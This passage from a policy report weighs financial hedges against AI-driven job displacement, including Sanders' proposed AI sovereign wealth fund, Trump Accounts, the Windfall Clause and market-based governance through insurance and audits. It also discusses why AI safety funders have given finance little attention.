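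The 5% may be hard to pay. The fund could not sell its shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), and Sanders said the money would come from dividends. The companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion, because other shareholders would own half the shares. Many AI companies make losses, as Sanders acknowledged, and large American companies typically pay dividends of only a little over 1% of their value. A 1% dividend would provide about $200 per person.

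The bill would cover future firms, because a new AI company would owe half its stock once it passed the sales threshold. In the example of the fund, half of the new firms' profits would raise the owners' income from 60 to 105. But the government would not have paid half of the start-up costs, as it does in effect when it lets founders deduct them. A company worth 20 times its sales would owe $2 billion of stock on the day its sales reached $200 million, and nothing the day before. Its founders would have a strong reason to keep its sales below the threshold or to start the company abroad.

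The Center Square cites analysts who expect the bill to drive AI companies offshore. The bill's anti-avoidance rules would cover a company that moved abroad if people in the United States still ran it or if most of its shareholders stayed the same. The rules would be less effective against founders who started their companies abroad. The tax would also fall on ordinary shareholders, so a worker who had bought AI shares as a hedge could lose up to half of that hedge.

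The bill has little chance of becoming law soon, and the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies or shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional.

### Should the regulator own the companies?

A government that owns half an industry may regulate it badly. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the federal government buys from AI companies, investigates them and can prosecute them, and argues that it could not do these things neutrally as an owner (reported by Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). American Action Forum adds that government ownership could protect the dominant firms from competition.

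This objection matters especially for a fund meant to protect people from AI. If the government paid every voter a dividend from AI profits, a decision to halt a dangerous model would reduce those payments. Sanders wants a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, to use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt the public. But the commission would also have a duty to keep the fund solvent, and a later president could choose members who cared more about the dividend. A profit tax creates some of the same conflict, since the government loses revenue when it restricts a profitable company, though it does not put officials in charge of shareholder votes.

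Smaller stakes would reduce the conflict but provide much less protection. Norway's wealth fund, which Sanders cites with approval, owns at most 10% of any listed company, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes with AI companies, but the White House had published no details by July. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $9. No federal wealth fund exists, although Trump ordered plans for one in February 2025.

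OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and Anthropic has also suggested national funds with AI holdings. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the two companies may want insurance for themselves against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. A government that owned a stake might be reluctant to let them fail. Sanders' bill would forbid its fund to bail out AI companies, but Congress could still rescue them with other money.

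Alaska shows that a public fund can last. Its Permanent Fund has saved oil revenue since 1976 and has paid residents a dividend since 1982, according to Fortune (2026). But the state also uses the fund to support its budget when oil prices fall, and the dividend has varied from more than $3,200 in 2022 to $1,200 in 2026. The fund holds $91 billion, or about $120,000 per resident, so the 2026 dividend is about 1% of its value. Sanders' fund would start with about $20,000 per person. DeHaven points out that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled, so they did not have to take half of any private company.

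Britain has a public AI fund too, but it would hardly help a displaced worker. The government launched the fund in 2026 to support domestic start-ups. It has £500 million, or about £7 per resident.

### Accounts that people own themselves

Individual accounts are harder for a later government to take back, because the money already belongs to the saver. Under a 2025 law, the United States deposits $1,000 in a "Trump Account" for each citizen born between 2025 and 2028. The accounts invest in funds that track American shares, and the child generally cannot withdraw the money before 18. According to TAG24, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would like to add government stakes in AI companies to the accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a national fund. Rich donors have started to contribute, and Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown plans to join them, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's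 Tom Brown plans to donate to Trump's investment accounts for kids* (2026).

The accounts are a small hedge, and they go to children rather than to the adults who could lose their jobs to AI. If shares returned 5% a year after inflation, a $1,000 deposit would grow to about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. A 45-year-old who lost her job to AI in 2030 would receive nothing, and her child's account would still be locked.

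Accounts large enough to protect workers would cost about $20 trillion, nearly three times the estimated value of Sanders' fund. At the prices in Chen's model, a household needs about $150,000 of AI stocks to replace a lost $12,500 a year, and the total assumes giving that much to each of roughly 130 million American households. Like any index fund, the accounts would also own new firms only after much of the gain had gone to the founders.

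Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mentions universal capital accounts as one option, according to Roll Call. He also suggests that taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could finance a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. These taxes would let the government see how large the displacement was before directing money to the people hurt by it, whereas accounts require the government to commit the money in advance.

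### A promise from the companies

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) propose that AI companies make the commitment themselves. Each company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever exceeded a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. They argue that American corporate law permits such a promise. Signing it costs a company almost nothing, because profits on that scale are so unlikely. The best time to ask is now, before anyone knows which company will earn them.

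Suppose a company promised to give away 20% of any yearly profit above 1% of world output. World output is about $120 trillion, so the threshold would be $1.2 trillion. Anthropic's revenue, at its recent rate of $17 billion a quarter, is less than 6% of that. If a company did make a $2 trillion profit, it would owe $160 billion, or about $20 for each person in the world. The money could go to countries with no AI companies to tax, but a translator who had lost a year's pay would need far more than $20.

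The clause could also fail to pay during severe displacement. If 50 companies each earned $500 billion by replacing workers, their combined profits would be $25 trillion and none of them would owe anything. A company close to the threshold could stay under it by spending its profits on more computing power. A company rich enough to owe the money might also have the influence to escape the promise, unless a trust or another named beneficiary had the right to sue. A court could enforce such a contract against a company that had signed it, but not against a competitor founded ten years later.

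## Why have financial approaches had less attention than regulation and alignment research?

Chen's paper calls financial approaches to AI disasters "strikingly under-discussed" compared with regulation and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It cites no evidence for this. The AI agents that wrote the sentence also reviewed the literature. They missed Andrews and Farboodi's study of bond yields, as Chen admits, and left out the proposals for AI insurance and catastrophe bonds. They therefore could not judge well how much had been written, and the claim needs other evidence.

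### How much attention has finance had?

There is no good measure of how much attention each approach has had. No published count of papers seems to separate finance from regulation, and anyone making one would have to decide whether a proposal for compulsory liability insurance counts as finance or regulation.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* sorts 323 events in the field's history, from 2005 to June 2026, into 18 directions of work. The directions it names include AI control, forecasting and governance, but none is about insurance or markets. Technical safety work accounts for about 60% of events since 2024, though the author warns that the counts partly reflect where they looked. A paper on AI insurance would also probably count as governance. Similarly, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* groups 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended for grants by cause, so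 research on AI insurance would simply count as AI.

Major reports offer only weak evidence about why financial approaches have had less attention. More than half of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is about risk management, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* highlights threat modelling, tests of dangerous capabilities and incident reporting among the report's risk management practices. The report's references include research on insurance, but as a way to cope with climate damage. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary, *International AI safety report 2026*, so a lack of emphasis on insurance would not imply a judgement against it. *The 2026 Singapore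 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for research to help institutions recover from disruption, which could include insurance.

Funders' priorities are better evidence. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, listed six subject areas. It mentioned legal liability and outside audits but not insurance or financial contracts, though Coefficient Giving would have considered exceptional proposals on other subjects. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) profiles 13 funders that together expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, with some double counting. None of the profiles lists insurance or hedging as a priority. The closest is the profile of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, wants liability laws.

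One smaller funder, the Foresight Institute, has asked for this work. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, open until the end of October 2026, had a section on AI insurance that invited proposals on how insurers could judge an AI developer, and on how catastrophe bonds or a mutual owned by developers could handle losses too large for an insurer. Foresight's grants are typically $30,000 to $100,000, with smaller amounts for insurance than for most other subjects. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announced $160 million, 1,600 times the top of Foresight's usual range, for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

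Chen's paper seems to be right about philanthropy, but insurers, brokers and exchanges pay for their own research, and the idea is not new to safety researchers. An October 2024 list of suggested research projects, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas*, included "Designing markets for AI risks". Since then Trout, CSIS, AI Frontiers and others have published the insurance and bond proposals described earlier. Nearly all of these would protect businesses or the victims of accidents. Very few people have worked on the subject of Chen's paper, how a household could hedge against displacement, so the claim of neglect is much stronger there.

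### Four ways for markets to govern AI

The broadest of the recent proposals also thinks that researchers have concentrated on regulation. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that the field has mostly studied rules and international cooperation, and that markets could do more to make AI safer. They describe four mechanisms and give an example of each from another industry:

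| Mechanism | How it puts pressure on a company | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Insurers charge risky customers more or refuse to cover them | Owners of commercial buildings put on new roofs when premiums rose |
| Auditing | Outsiders check the company's claims, and customers and investors react | Zoom hired security firms after people found flaws in its video calls |
| Procurement | A large buyer makes suppliers meet its standards | NASA set strict requirements for its contractors on the Apollo programme |
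| Due diligence | Investors examine a company's risks before they put money in | BP disclosed more about its risks after its 2010 oil spill |

Only insurance moves a loss to someone else. The other three could make a disaster less likely, but they would not pay anyone after one. Much of what people call a market approach to AI is therefore meant to prevent harm, not to hedge against it.

The examples are less favourable to markets than Tomei and colleagues suggest. Insurance worked well for roofs because the owners would have paid for the damage themselves and an insurer can easily inspect a roof. In Zoom's case, the Federal Trade Commission also intervened. It accused the company of misleading users about its encryption, and a 2020 settlement required Zoom to run a security programme with outside assessments every two years.

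Investors care about a risk to the extent that it might cost them money. BP's investors acted only after a disaster that cost the company $65 billion. Tomei and colleagues credit these investors with BP's decision to spend $5 billion a year on moving away from oil and gas. But in February 2025, soon after their paper appeared, BP cut its planned low-carbon spending by more than $5 billion a year under pressure from investors who wanted higher profits.

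Procurement gives governments a lot of influence over companies that want their business. The American military, with a yearly budget of $916 billion, is the world's largest single customer. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes independent checks on leading AI companies, points out that some developers do not sell to governments. Strict purchasing standards can also keep out small suppliers that cannot afford to comply.

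All four mechanisms need reliable information about AI systems, which developers have reasons to withhold or distort. Tomei and colleagues cite research identifying 43 questionable practices that can make a model look better than it is but fall short of outright misconduct. They want companies to disclose their risks in a standard form, so that insurers and investors can compare them without AI expertise. They do not claim that markets alone could protect the public.

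### Why has finance received less attention?

No survey seems to have asked funders or researchers why they chose other work, so any explanation involves some guessing. The best-documented explanation is that hedges fall outside many funders' aims. Coefficient Giving excluded governance work that had no major relevance to global catastrophes, and judged applications partly on whether they could make a catastrophe less likely or less severe. A contract that pays translators who lose their work would not meet that criterion, however well it worked. Most of SFF's grants go towards reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, and no payout helps anyone after extinction. It is fairly safe to infer that these aims caused the neglect.

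Contracts on AI also lack data and clear definitions. Foresight Institute's open questions include how to estimate damages, who should pay and who would make them pay. These gaps explain why companies sell so little cover, but they explain the lack of research less well. Unanswered questions often attract researchers, who started work on alignment before there were advanced AI systems to study.

Another possible reason is that no single organisation can create a missing market. A charity can pay ten people to study how AI models work and publish the results without anyone's permission, whereas a contract on translators' pay needs a trusted index, an exchange, a regulator's consent and traders on both sides. The futures on computing power described earlier show how slow this can be even for large exchanges. This may have put funders off, but that is conjecture. At least one funder, Coefficient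 Giving, now wants to build institutions. Its *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found AI safety organisations, cites finance's independent auditors and deposit insurance as examples of the safety institutions that AI has lacked.

The field's background probably matters too. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* describes the early organisations as mostly philosophical institutes, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, along with mathematicians at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Researchers working on large AI models became more prominent after 2020. Cowen's complaint that effective altruists do not understand finance fits this history, but he bases it on people he knows. Some of the funders that Manifund profiles do have financial experience. JueYan Zhang, founder of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, managed portfolios at BlackRock, and the investor Jan Beckers co-founded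 the foundation behind another fund. Neither fund's profile mentions hedging, so a lack of financial knowledge cannot be the whole explanation.

Some people may avoid the subject because profiting from a disaster seems wrong. That feeling helped end the Pentagon's plan for a market on political violence, but there is little direct evidence that it has held back financial work on AI risk. AI safety funders' concern about conflicts of interest is better documented. Coefficient Giving invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial stake in the policies it supports. A funder this careful might hesitate to fund a group that also sold contracts on AI disasters, though this is a guess.

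### Is the neglect justified?

For extinction, it is, because only prevention can help.

The case is weaker for disasters that people survive. Foresight Institute argues that insurance would give a judgement of AI risk from outside developers and government. It expects near misses and security failures before any full loss of control, and insurers could learn from these. Insurers could also reward careful developers with lower premiums. Both arguments depend on insurers being able to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. Otherwise, a high price might only reflect that the product is new, as with the early cyber bonds.

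A third argument is that people who expect compensation may be less inclined to oppose AI. Chen's model supports this for displacement, though the model has the flaws described earlier. Whether less opposition is a benefit depends on one's view of AI. Someone who believes AI could kill everyone may be glad that workers want to slow it down, even if the workers are worried about something else.

Financial approaches can deserve more money than they get now even if they matter less than alignment research. One per cent of the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give this year is $18.5 million, enough for 185 grants at the top of Foresight's usual range. Redirecting that amount would have little effect on alignment research. A few such grants could show whether a wage index or an AI loss index is workable, and even a negative result would be useful.

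### Does finance compete with regulation or depend on it?

Tomei and colleagues use a simple formula for what a risky project is worth to a company:

Value = E − λσ

E is the expected profit, σ is the standard deviation of profit, and λ measures how much the company dislikes uncertainty. E includes only the company's own gains and losses, so harm to other people does not count unless the company has to pay for it.

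Suppose an AI product has an expected profit of $10 million with a standard deviation of $4 million, and λ is 0.5. The product also has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm to strangers. A safeguard that costs $1 million would halve that chance. If the company is liable, an insurer will cover the harm for three times the expected loss:

| Situation | Expected profit | Standard deviation | Value to the company |
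|---|---|---|---|
| Not liable, no safeguard | $10 million | $4 million | $8 million |
| Not liable, with safeguard | $9 million | $4 million | $7 million |
| Liable and uninsured, no safeguard | $9 million | $31.9 million | −$6.9 million |
| Liable and insured, no safeguard | $7 million | $4 million | $5 million |
| Liable and insured, with safeguard | $7.5 million | $4 million | $5.5 million |

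Without liability, the company has no reason to buy insurance or the safeguard. With liability but no insurance, it abandons the product. If it can buy insurance, it goes ahead and pays for the safeguard, because the safeguard cuts its premium from $3 million to $1.5 million. This works only if the insurer can check that the safeguard exists, which may require an audit, and if the company could pay $1 billion.

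Information also affects λ. Tomei and colleagues suggest that investors who know little about an AI system may be too cautious or too bold. In their illustration, a given lack of information multiplies λ by 1.65 or by 0.61, which would make the unregulated product worth $6.7 million or $8.8 million instead of $8 million. The example shows that better disclosure could either increase or reduce investment in AI, though its figures are not estimates.

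*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) calls insurance a more powerful lever than regulation alone. It proposes that each AI system receive a risk score and that insurers refuse to cover systems without a certificate, so that nobody could sell them. But a company can sell an uninsured product unless the law or its customers require insurance, and the proposal itself assumes that uncertified systems would be illegal. The law also relies on insurance, since liability deters harm only when someone can price the risk and assign it to a responsible party, a point the paper cites from the economist Steven Shavell.

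*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments require audits in case insurers, investors and business customers do not create enough demand for them. It accepts that a mandate could burden companies without making AI much safer. But an insurer pricing AI risk would benefit from the results, whoever required the audits.

Finance and regulation can still compete politically. Tomei and colleagues present markets partly as an answer to critics who say regulation harms competition and growth. A government that wanted to avoid a fight with AI companies could accept voluntary insurance in place of liability rules. The companies would then have no reason to buy the insurance, as in the first row of the table.

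Protection against displacement depends much less on AI regulation. An audit of an AI model would not show what translators will earn in five years, and liability insurance would not cover their lost pay. Workers would need better wage statistics, access to shares, and taxes or public funds, which are mostly handled by economists, financial regulators and legislatures. That may be another reason AI safety funders have left the subject alone. Some are now moving closer to it. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is developing a separate programme on AI's economic effects, according to Manifund. Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Epoch AI, worth $68 million, will help pay for new work on the economics of AI.
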